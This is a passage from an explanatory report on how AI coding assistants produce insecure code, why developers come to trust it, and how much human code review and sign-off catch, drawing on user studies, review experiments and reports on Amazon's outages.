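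Wu and colleagues attribute the order to the source of each defence. A careful programmer checks array bounds as part of writing good code. Deciding which data to withhold requires a rule about how people will use the program, and the agent's instructions contained no such rule. When the researchers added a sentence asking for secure code, three of the four agents they retested improved by 15 to 21 percentage points overall, but request forgery and information exposure still ranked near the bottom.

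Developers may see little sign that code is insecure. For a Java service that imports archives of settings in YAML, a text format, Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line class and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a problem with corrupt archives that those checks revealed. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed against all four attacks. The flaw was in a single ordinary-looking call, `new Yaml().load(text)`, which lets an uploaded file determine which Java objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed.

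If models keep removing the flaws that developers know how to spot, the remaining ones will be harder to spot on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 programs are insecure. Forty have a familiar flaw, which their developers recognise 40% of the time, and 20 have an obscure one, which they recognise 10% of the time. A better model then removes 30 of the familiar flaws and none of the obscure ones.

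| | Familiar flaws | Obscure flaws | Recognised | Recognition rate | Insecure but trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 20 | 16 + 2 = 18 of 60 | 30% | 42 |
| Better model | 10 | 20 | 4 + 2 = 6 of 30 | 20% | 24 |

The recognition rate falls by a third even though the developers are as good at spotting each kind of flaw as before. They also trust fewer insecure programs, 24 instead of 42. That benefit could shrink if developers who rarely find anything wrong stop looking, because they would then recognise fewer flaws of both kinds.

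None of these experiments or benchmarks tested this inference. The Gemini results are consistent with it, since Gemini's users stored passwords more safely and rated their code slightly higher, but almost all of them still overlooked request forgery. However, flaws that models struggle to avoid are not necessarily hard for people to notice. A developer who knows the business may see that a page reveals too much about a customer, yet miss a memory error that an agent would have avoided. Testing the idea would require developers to rate the security of code from older and newer models, and examiners to record which kinds of flaw each program contained.

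## How a developer comes to trust insecure code

A developer has several chances to notice a flaw before trusting the code that contains it. They ask for the code, see the output, test it, decide whether to accept it, and later judge how secure it is. Experiments cover the output and the decision to accept it fairly well, but the evidence that passing a test makes code seem secure comes mostly from developers' own remarks.

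One small web function can illustrate the whole path. It comes from *From Preventive to Reactive*, in which Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them program. The developers used Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal and can edit files and execute commands. They could choose to build a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The feature was a web address, `/update-profile`, where users of a site change their display name and biography. According to the task, the user's device would send data like this:

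```
{ "user_id": 123, "display_name": "Example Name", "bio": "Example Bio" }
```

### The request

The task did not mention that people should be able to change only their own profile. A developer who wants that rule has to add it to the prompt, but none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, whichever task they chose. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12, but everywhere else the researchers write that nobody did.) Some of them left security out even though they had described the relevant risks minutes earlier in the interview.

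The setting may have made the developers less careful than usual. They weren't paid, nobody would ever use the code, and the interview took up an average of 35 minutes of a 45- to 60-minute session. One developer was satisfied with the agent's code but said it wouldn't have satisfied them at work.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, because a prompt invites the developer to describe what the code should do. This fits the account of one participant, who said that security considerations "take a backseat in my head" when they use AI. But the researchers did not watch anyone work without AI, so they can't show that security thinking moved. Before these tools existed, developers also failed to apply what they knew about security. Jost and colleagues cite an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 20 students had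 to store passwords, and those who understood the security concepts did not always write secure code.

Two of the experiments with control groups also counted prompts about security. In one, Perry and colleagues report that 4.3% of users mentioned security or safety in a prompt. That matches two of all 47 participants, but only 33 had the assistant, so the real share was probably about 6%. One of the two first asked how to print in C and added "make this more secure" only in the next prompt.

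In the Adelaide experiment, participants knew that examiners would judge the security of their code, yet only 7 of 44 referred to security in their prompts. Five of the seven had copied the wording of the task, such as the phrase "securely connect to the server". The code that Copilot returned to such prompts still contained one or two of the three mistakes the examiners were looking for. The word "securely" doesn't specify which checks the code needs, and a developer who doesn't know about the hostname check can't ask for it.

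The other two participants raised security deliberately. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the participant asked it to check again, Copilot corrected the mistake. The other participant had a working Google login and asked for a security review. Copilot recommended encrypting stored credentials, but according to Mousavi and colleagues, the participant ended the task without changing anything.

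All three studies found that developers seldom ask for security. How much this contributes to insecure code depends on the tool. A comment asking for secure code did not help Copilot in the 2021 test, but a similar sentence clearly improved most of the agents retested with it in 2026.

### The output

For the profile task, one developer received code that worked roughly like this:

```
data = request.get_json()
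profile = profiles[data["user_id"]]
profile.display_name = data["display_name"]
profile.bio = data["bio"]
```

The function accepts whatever user number arrives in the request, so user 123 can replace it with 124 and change somebody else's profile. A safe version would take the number from the login session, which the server controls. The developer noticed the problem immediately, but the agent had followed the task description, which put the user's number in the data.

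Researchers have documented this step best, because they can measure a model's output without recruiting developers. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication of the first Copilot test, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Agents in 2026 still write many programs that work but are insecure, at least on tasks where a flaw is likely.

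An AI assistant's output gives developers few signs of which parts need care. Participants in the study by Bappy and colleagues trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. One complained that an assistant sometimes "says garbage very confidently", describing parts of a project that did not exist. Developers discover that kind of error when they look for the part described, but they may not notice a missing permission check because nothing in the output refers to it.

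The developer may also miss what they would have read while looking for a solution. In the Stanford study, for example, participant 1008 added a missing import to the assistant's signing function. An error message was enough to identify the missing library, so the participant could fix the code without opening the documentation, which describes the library as insecure. Someone who has to find a signing library themselves is more likely to see the warning and may also learn about alternatives.

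This account is plausible, but no experiment has isolated the effect of unread documentation. The harm an assistant does also depends largely on what it replaces. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 54 Android developers in which those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant may therefore do a lot of harm if it replaces official documentation but none if it replaces a forum. Developers with an assistant also don't necessarily stop reading documentation. In the Gemini experiment, two-thirds of the 159 participants were using Gemini, and 90 of the 159 said they had consulted official documentation.

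### The test

A developer who tests the profile function will probably send the example data, see the name change and get a message that the update succeeded. The test is useful, but it only covers a user who edits their own profile.

Two participants relied on tests of whether their code worked when they needed to know whether it was secure. Participant 1008 submitted the signing function once it had passed the participant's own tests. Such tests do not reveal the usual flaw on that task, a poor source of random numbers, because a signature made with a predictable number looks as valid as any other. Participant 1040 wondered whether a key had to be a prime number and then decided: "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". A test can show that code runs with a certain key, but not that an attacker would be unable to break the code.

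Four years later, one of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed described the same habit in ordinary work: "If it runs and tests pass, I usually just commit it" (that is, record it in the project).

Surveys suggest that developers commonly judge assistants this way. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee et al., 2023) surveyed 238 people, most of them students who had also programmed for pay. Of the 44 who explained why they trusted tools that generate code from a description, 28 said the code worked correctly. Of the 140 who explained their distrust, 112 said the code was wrong or did not fit their needs. Only three people in the survey gave security as a reason for distrust. In the Gemini experiment, 17 participants trusted the tool because its suggestions mostly worked, and 26 mistrusted it because some had not.

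These answers show that people judge assistants largely by whether the code works, but they do not prove that a passed test makes anyone rate code as more secure. To establish that, researchers would have to give people equally insecure programs, let only some of them see the program pass its tests, and compare the security ratings, which none of these studies did.

### The decision to accept

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Psychologists described it in people working with other automated systems long before AI assistants existed. Bappy and colleagues note that the bias tends to grow when a tool performs well on average, because its occasional failures become harder to notice.

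As an AI assistant makes fewer mistakes, checking its code turns up fewer flaws for the same effort, which can tempt developers to stop checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs five minutes to check a suggestion properly and that one suggestion in ten has a flaw. Checking every suggestion turns up a flaw every 50 minutes on average. If a better model makes the same mistake once in a hundred suggestions, finding one takes more than eight hours. Stopping may even be reasonable for code that matters little, but each remaining flaw is as dangerous as before, and a developer who has stopped checking is less likely to catch it.

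The best experimental evidence on whether developers accept insecure suggestions comes from Oh and colleagues, who watched 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no tool. The researchers built both tools to suggest insecure code on the study's tasks and did not tell the participants. The results therefore show how developers respond to insecure suggestions, not how often ordinary assistants make them.

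Participants had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and use an operating-system command to look up a website's address. All but one of the 90 solutions worked. The table shows how many people's code had each flaw and, in brackets, how many of them took the flaw from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Code from a description | Completion while typing | No tool |
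|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The developers who got whole pieces of code took the insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those who got completions. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated each person's four results as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

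On the database task, the tool could hardly make the results worse, because nine of the ten people without it also wrote code open to SQL injection, but it did change where the flaw came from. On the encryption and system command tasks, people without a tool did much better than those with one, so the tool's insecure suggestions must explain much of the difference.

The researchers' observations explain why the two tools had such different effects. People who could ask for a whole piece of code typically typed a short description such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the logic of the answer and submitted it if the output was right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. Most of the developers with the completion tool first searched the web, then pasted or retyped what they found. They often knew what they wanted to write by the time the tool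 made a suggestion, and ignored it.

Two cases come close to pure automation bias. One security specialist had already chosen a sound encryption mode when the program failed for an unrelated reason. While fixing the error, the specialist accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals patterns. They also accepted the tool's fixed key, later saying they "really believed it would sort me out with a key of the perfect length". Another developer used the tool for the first two tasks but refused to use it for the third, because they had noticed that its code made them stop considering other solutions.

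A third developer, also a security specialist, tried to avoid the fixed key by generating a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and accepted the tool's version. Time pressure seems to explain this choice better than bias does. The same developer added a filter against command injection, which Oh and colleagues present as an example of secure code. The published filter rejects two special characters but allows semicolons, which also separate commands in a Unix shell, so the researchers too seem to have accepted a defence that looked right.

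The experiment shows that developers often accept insecure code that a tool writes for them, but not that they accept it because a machine wrote it. Testing for that cause would require a comparison in which some participants received the same code from a colleague or a forum. Five of the completion group's eight SQL injection flaws did not come from the tool, which suggests that people are not very critical of other sources either.

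Some developers trust the code because they think the AI knows more than they do. A Stanford participant who was weak in JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did", and a developer interviewed in 2026 said that the AI should know more about security than they do. Ten Gemini users trusted it because of the data behind it, and six because Google had made it. Neither is a reason to believe that a particular function is secure, for example that it checks who is logged in.

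### Whether experience helps

It would be reassuring if experienced developers caught what others miss, but the studies disagree, partly because they measure different kinds of experience.

In the Gemini experiment, participants with more years of programming experience tended to write somewhat more secure code. Experience correlated only weakly with security score, at 0.2, and accounted for about 4% of the variation. Eleven of Gemini's users said their knowledge or experience helped them judge its suggestions, and Jost and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the correlation. But they estimated the effect of experience across all three groups, including the one without AI, and did not report whether it was stronger among people who had suggestions to check. They also couldn't see anyone's prompts.

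Security experience brought no measurable benefit in that experiment, but in the Stanford study's regression across all tasks, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of a good security grade (p = 0.049). That effect was about as large as the one estimated for the assistant. Perry and colleagues also found that participants with security experience copied less of the assistant's code on three of the five tasks, although the difference on the directory task was negligible.

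Oh and colleagues recruited 12 people who worked mainly in cybersecurity, four for each group. Judging by the published results, the specialists with a tool accepted its insecure suggestion in 20 of 32 cases, compared with 26 of 48 for the other developers. The specialists did better than the other developers with the tool that wrote whole pieces of code, and worse with the tool that completed code. With four specialists per group, neither difference means much, but there is no sign that working in security protected them.

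One explanation for the conflict is that "security experience" is a poor measure of what someone knows. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, 194 of the 238 participants said they had some. Participants then saw two short pieces of code, one with a key-handling flaw and one with an encryption flaw. Only 20 people found both. The correlation between claimed experience and quiz score was 0.18. Yet people who claimed security experience were more willing to trust an assistant's code, perhaps because they expected to spot any problem in it.

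Bappy and colleagues looked at a different kind of experience, namely whether developers had started their careers before, during or after the spread of AI tools. This did not predict who noticed problems. Only two of the 14 developers found a security issue that the task had not mentioned. The one who spotted the missing permission check had about a year and a half of experience and had started while AI tools were spreading. The other had started before the tools spread. After fixing a bug in a file-upload function, this developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained and learned that attackers might overload the service.

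Two successes are too few to reveal a pattern. The cohorts are also doubtful. Everyone in the study had one to five years of experience, and three of the six people in the earliest cohort had only two or three, although the researchers defined that cohort as people who started before 2022. The finding is therefore not good evidence that experience makes no difference.

In the successful cases, developers knew about the particular flaw or had the habit of asking about it. The developer who caught the profile flaw knew that a server must not take a user's identity from the request. The Stanford participants who solved the directory task knew how to resolve a path, or found out by searching. A long career makes such knowledge more likely but does not guarantee that a developer knows about a given flaw. This would explain why experience helps a little on average but so often fails in a given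 case. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring developers' knowledge of a specific flaw beforehand and then seeing who accepts code that contains it.

### The later belief

Once the profile function is in use, people change their names and biographies with it, and each successful update looks like further evidence that the code is sound. Unless someone attacks or reviews the function, the developer has no new reason to doubt it.

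The high self-ratings in several experiments show that many developers believe insecure code is secure, but not that an assistant strengthens this belief. Researchers collected the ratings soon after the work, when participants could still remember what they had checked. The researchers did not ask them again weeks later, so it is plausible but untested that the belief lasts or grows.

A trial of working speed shows how far developers can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the early-2025 trial, in which sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and researchers randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

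This result may also apply to security, since time is much easier to observe than a vulnerability. The developers recorded how long they spent on each task and were still wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. But to estimate a speed-up, a developer has to imagine doing the same task without AI, while to rate the security of their code, they only have to judge the code in front of them. The trial is evidence that a tool can feel more helpful than it is, but it is not evidence about insecure code.

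It also describes tools that developers have since replaced. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers (between 38% less and 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (between 15% less and 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that benefited most, and METR thinks AI likely speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025.

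It is harder to say whether developers still overestimate the benefit, because the new trial could not establish the true speed-up. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

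METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. The researchers suspect that their colleagues lowered their estimates because they had the 2025 result in mind, but could not tell whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

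## What human sign-off can and cannot catch

A developer who wrongly believes their code is secure has no reason to hold it back, so the flaw goes into use unless somebody else finds it first. Many companies rely on a colleague's approval to catch such flaws. The protection this gives depends on who decides which changes need a close review, and on how often a close review finds the flaw.

### Who decides that code needs a review

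Under the loosest rule, developers approve their own code, including code that an AI assistant wrote for them. Some teams let developers decide whether to ask for a review when a change seems risky. The strictest rule requires a second person to approve every change, however confident the developer is.

The experiments that collected self-ratings included code authors but no reviewers. Their results apply directly to self-approval and requested reviews, which both depend on the author noticing that something may be wrong. They are only indirect evidence about compulsory review, where an author's overconfidence does less damage unless the reviewer comes to share it.

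### How many flawed changes get through

A small model shows how much the arrangement matters. Let p be the share of changes that contain a security flaw, s the chance that a flawed change gets a close review, and d the chance that the review finds the flaw. Review catches a flawed change with probability s × d, so it misses one with probability 1 − sd. The share of all changes that go into use with a flaw is:

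p(1 − sd)

If p is 0.3 and d is 0.5, then 300 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and a close review finds the flaw in half of the flawed changes it covers. Both values are round numbers chosen for illustration.

The value of s can come from the Adelaide experiment. Mousavi and colleagues found that 8 of 44 developers recognised their code as insecure without AI, and 3 of 44 did with Copilot. Suppose that only developers who recognise a flaw ask for a review.

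| Which flawed changes get a close review | s | Reviewed | Found | In use with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose authors recognise the flaw, no AI | 8/44 | 55 | 27 | 273 |
| Those whose authors recognise the flaw, Copilot | 3/44 | 20 | 10 | 290 |
| Those whose authors recognise it or are neutral, with or without Copilot | 13/44 | 89 | 44 | 256 |
| All of them (compulsory review) | 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

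Copilot adds 17 flawed changes in this example, but chance could easily explain the difference in recognition rates behind that number. Relying on authors to request a review when they have doubts works poorly with or without an assistant. Authors working without AI still let through 273 of 300 flawed changes, and compulsory review would prevent 123 of those.

Better reviewers would hardly help, because developers never request a review for most flawed changes. Even if every requested review found the flaw, 245 flawed changes would still go into use without AI and 280 with Copilot. Slightly better code would do more to offset Copilot's apparent disadvantage. If Copilot users wrote 282 flawed changes instead of 300, about 273 would go into use, the same as without AI.

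The model favors compulsory review in one respect, because it uses the same detection rate, d, for every review. A colleague who hears "I'm not sure this login is secure" knows what to look for, while someone working through a queue of changes may not. Even so, requested reviews without AI catch only about 9% of all the flaws in this example, or 18% if reviewers never miss one, so compulsory review does better if it catches a larger share than that.

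The comparison also leaves out the work of reviewing sound code. Compulsory review means checking the 700 sound changes as well as the 300 flawed ones. The Adelaide experiment produced no secure solutions, so it cannot show how often developers would ask for reviews of secure code.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Researchers can measure d by planting a flaw in code and asking people to review it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, did this with 146 people. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience, and most reviewed code every day. They reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Participants knew the study was about code review, but the researchers did not mention security until afterwards.

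For 80 participants, the change allowed SQL injection because it joined an employee's identifier into a database command. The other 66 received a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. For example, if a program subtracts the days requested from the days remaining, a request for −5 days would add five.

In a study by Braz and colleagues, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found a SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found an unchecked quantity. Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, and developers can prevent both by handling that input properly. The researchers argue that SQL injection is easier to find because reviewers have seen the attack in textbooks, whereas they have to work out the attack on an unchecked quantity themselves.

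The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of 28 then found the SQL injection, and 7 of 52 found the unchecked quantity. Some of them had known enough to find the vulnerability the first time but had not been paying attention to security. One participant explained that they had at first been "more inclined to look for code correctness".

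But 60 of the 146 participants missed the flaw both times. Some did not know that such code was dangerous. Others mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check participants' effort, for the vulnerability. Only 76 people found that bug, so reviewers also often missed an error of the kind they were looking for.

These participants were volunteers reviewing an unfamiliar program with nothing at stake, and a developer who knows the project might do better. But reviewers can miss security flaws even when they are looking for them. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws, and none of the developers found all seven.

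### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

If many reviewers miss flaws because they are thinking about something else, the easiest remedy is to ask them to think about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* by having 150 people review a 160-line Java change that lets users register for a web service. They told all participants to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, as reviewers often know to be true of a change from an AI agent.

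The change had two flaws. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, exposing them to anyone with access to it. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm so fast that an attacker who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses.

One group reviewed the code without extra guidance. The researchers told the others that they were interested in security issues and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Some of the others also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions relevant to this change.

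| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, security instructions raised the share of flaws that people found from 12% to 54% across both flaws, or about four and a half times. That is a large effect for a request that takes almost no effort. The abstract says the instruction makes detection eight times as probable, but eight is the ratio of the odds, and it exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of percentages.

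Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction, although both contained questions that pointed to the two flaws. A question can direct a reviewer to the scrambling algorithm, but one who does not know that MD5 is weak may still see nothing wrong. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason people gave for missing that flaw.

The table below replaces the model's assumed d of 0.5 with these detection rates. It covers compulsory review of the same 1,000 changes, assuming that all 300 flawed changes resemble one of the two flaws and that reviewers approve every change in which they find no flaw.

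| Type of flaw and instructions | d | Approved | Flawed among them | Share of approved changes with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Logged password, no security instructions | 3% | 991 | 291 | 29% |
| Weak scrambling, no security instructions | 21% | 936 | 236 | 25% |
| Logged password, told to look for security issues | 46% | 861 | 161 | 19% |
| Weak scrambling, told to look for security issues | 61% | 817 | 117 | 14% |

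When reviewers aren't told to look for security problems, compulsory review is no better at catching flaws like the logged password than waiting for Copilot's users to doubt their own code. A manager learns almost nothing about security from such an approval, since 29% of approved changes are flawed, compared with 30% of changes before review. When reviewers are told to look for security problems, approval is real but weak evidence that a change is secure, because roughly one in five to seven approved changes still has a flaw.

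The effect may be smaller at work. Participants heard the request once, just before a single review, while an employee would see it on every change and might stop noticing it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence that a company's security standards for reviews could prompt reviewers to pay attention to security.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers pay little attention to security in ordinary code reviews. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites research by di Biase and colleagues, which found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because it would also be low if Chromium's developers submitted code with few security flaws.

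Some reviewers do not think security is their job. Three people in the 2022 experiment gave this reason for missing the weak scrambling, and one assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Adding approvers will not help much if each assumes that another is checking security.

### Longer changes and less time

In the same experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither review time nor interruption length was significantly related to finding the weak scrambling, which used MD5. A plausible reason is that finding the logged password requires tracing what goes into the error message, which takes time, while anyone who knows MD5 is weak can reject it on sight, and extra time doesn't help those who don't know.

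Participants chose how long to spend, so the more conscientious ones may have both taken longer and found more. The result is still a warning about AI-written code, because assistants let developers produce more of it than reviewers can trace. Bappy and colleagues warn that when developers leave security to the review, security has to compete with time pressure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 300 of them flawed, and reviews them all with a d of 0.5. It puts 150 flawed changes into use. An AI assistant then doubles the output to 2,000 changes, with the same share of flaws, but the reviewers still have time for only 1,000 of them. Now s is 0.5, and the number of flawed changes in use is:

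2,000 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 450

The number of missed flaws has tripled to 450, although the assistant's code is no worse than the team's own. If the reviewers instead skimmed all 2,000 changes and found a quarter of the flaws, they would still miss 450. Without more reviewers, the number would return to 150 only if the assistant cut the share of flawed changes from 30% to 10%.

The detection rates in the two experiments are probably also too high for large changes, because the reviewers read only 137 to 160 lines. The programs in the largest tasks that Wu and colleagues set for agents were about 26 times as long on average.

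They also come from code that researchers wrote, not from an assistant's output. The nearest experiment with AI-written material, by Kaufman and colleagues, tested whether people could spot wrong assertions, not security flaws. An assistant's tidy code and fluent comments might lower d further, or reviewers might be more suspicious if they know that a machine wrote the code. Neither the Braz experiments nor Kaufman's compared the same flaw when attributed to a human and to an AI.

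A second reviewer can catch some of the flaws that the first one misses. If each reviewer finds half of the flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only a quarter, and the 150 flawed changes in the original example fall to 75. The second reviewer doesn't help if both always miss the same flaws.

Going by the 2021 results, at least one of two randomly chosen participants would have found the SQL injection about 88% of the time and the unchecked quantity about 38% of the time. Colleagues might do worse, because people who learned their habits from one another are likely to miss the same flaws.

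### What Amazon required after its outages

Amazon tightened its approval rules after outages in late 2025 and early 2026, but accounts conflict about what it required and what part AI played in the outages.

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report recounted by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter linked the outage to engineers' use of Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon replied that incidents involving misconfigured access controls can happen with any developer tool, AI or not. It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers rely on. A second person must now approve that access, but approving it doesn't necessarily involve reading the code.

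In early March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website within a week, and one kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported on an internal email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for e-commerce services. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the planned measures included a rule requiring more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

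In a public statement, Amazon called it "false" that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents complicate the denial. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the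 shop.

The most specific rule appears in a later NDTV report, which cites internal documents obtained by Business Insider. It describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. The rule depends on how important the system is, and the report does not limit it to changes made with AI, so the rule is compatible with Amazon's statement that it had no special approval requirement for engineers using AI.

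Jost and colleagues mention in the introduction to their Gemini experiment that an outage led Amazon to involve senior engineers because of AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times reported such a requirement, citing internal emails, but Amazon disputes it. The case does show a large company turning to human approval when its systems became unreliable. The accounts contain no figures on whether the extra reviews prevented anything, and they concern outages, not security flaws.

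For security, choosing reviewers by seniority may not help much. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the flaws in either of the Braz experiments. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code. People who habitually thought about vulnerabilities while coding were also more likely to find the logged password in the 2022 experiment. Senior engineers may be more useful for preventing outages, since they are more likely to know which other systems a change could bring down.

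### What a human reviewer adds

Sign-off is worth keeping, although low detection rates are a reason not to rely on it alone. A reviewer who finds only one flaw in five still prevents some harm, and reviewers of real projects do find flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, identified 413 changes with vulnerabilities, and concluded that code review can catch common types. Calculating a detection rate from those 413 changes would require knowing how many flaws everyone missed.

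Broader comparisons mostly suggest that review improves security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects in which Thompson and Wagner concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Braz and colleagues also cite research on Chromium by Meneely and colleagues that contradicts the idea that more reviews and reviewers make code safer. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because projects do not assign reviews at random. A careful project may review more and also write safer code, while a team may assign extra reviewers to a change because it already looks dangerous.

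The strongest argument for a human reviewer is that people know things about a program's use that do not appear in the code. In the 2022 experiment, only one participant noticed the logged password without being asked to consider security, and that participant worked for a bank that warns its staff about card numbers and similar data in logs. Another participant, who had been asked to consider security, recognised the data as personal information that European privacy law protects.

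That kind of knowledge matters most for the flaws that agents handled worst in the test by Wu and colleagues, such as showing users data they should not see. A reviewer who knows the customers may know which data to withhold. If Amazon's account is right, its wiki incident had a similar cause, and a colleague who knew that the page was out of date could have stopped the engineer. Reviewers lack this advantage when they come from another team and know no more about the system than the agent did.

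Automated checks also miss flaws. Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested GitHub Copilot's review feature in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* and found that it often missed SQL injection. In *Broken by Default* (2026), the scanner CodeQL found none of 90 proven flaws in AI-written code. Amro and Alalfi conclude that manual audits remain necessary. Their result shows that the tool isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught what it missed.

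Accountability can be a reason to require human sign-off regardless of how many vulnerabilities reviewers catch. Someone who has to approve a change can stop it, ask the author to explain it, and answer for the decision later. This could counter a tendency that Braz and colleagues describe from earlier research, in which developers introduce vulnerabilities because they think security is not their responsibility or expect colleagues and processes to handle it.

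Yet an approver can make that tendency worse. An author who knows someone else will check the code may check it less carefully, and the reviewer may assume the author has already tested it. If the company holds the approver responsible for a flaw that four out of five reviewers would have missed, it assigns blame without making the code safer. Accountability is more useful when the approver has the time, instructions and knowledge to refuse approval.

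### Oversight of AI work beyond code

Bappy and colleagues cite research from other kinds of security work to argue that people should oversee AI when it writes security-critical code. In one of these studies, experts handling security incidents usually preferred AI-assisted summaries, although more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections. The experts' preference was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, much as developers' self-ratings are a poor guide to the security of their code.

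In an experiment with ChainBuddy, an assistant that helps people build sequences of prompts for language models, Zhang and colleagues observed that users came to depend on it and often missed its errors. Having a person in the process was not enough because users had stopped looking critically at the output.

Bappy and colleagues also complain that current assistants do not mark which code is security-sensitive. In the model, a good warning would raise s for the changes most likely to contain a flaw, and might also raise d by showing the reviewer what to look for.

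Bappy and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues, who argue that overseers of agents that act on their own need an identifier for each agent, monitoring while it works and a log of what it did. Approving a finished result is too late if the agent has already changed a live system, and a reviewer who sees only the final code cannot tell which commands the agent ran. These measures would give overseers more to examine, but would also increase the amount someone has to read.

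## What makes developers' confidence more accurate or the code safer

Human reviewers miss many flaws, so teams also try to prevent flaws or find them with software. These measures can reduce the number of flaws or bring developers' confidence closer to the actual security of their code, but achieving one does not guarantee the other. In the HILDE experiment, participants' code had almost a third fewer vulnerabilities, while their confidence stayed about the same. A measure could also remove some flaws but make developers less likely to notice the rest, for example if they stop looking once a tool has checked the code.

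### Warning developers about a bad suggestion

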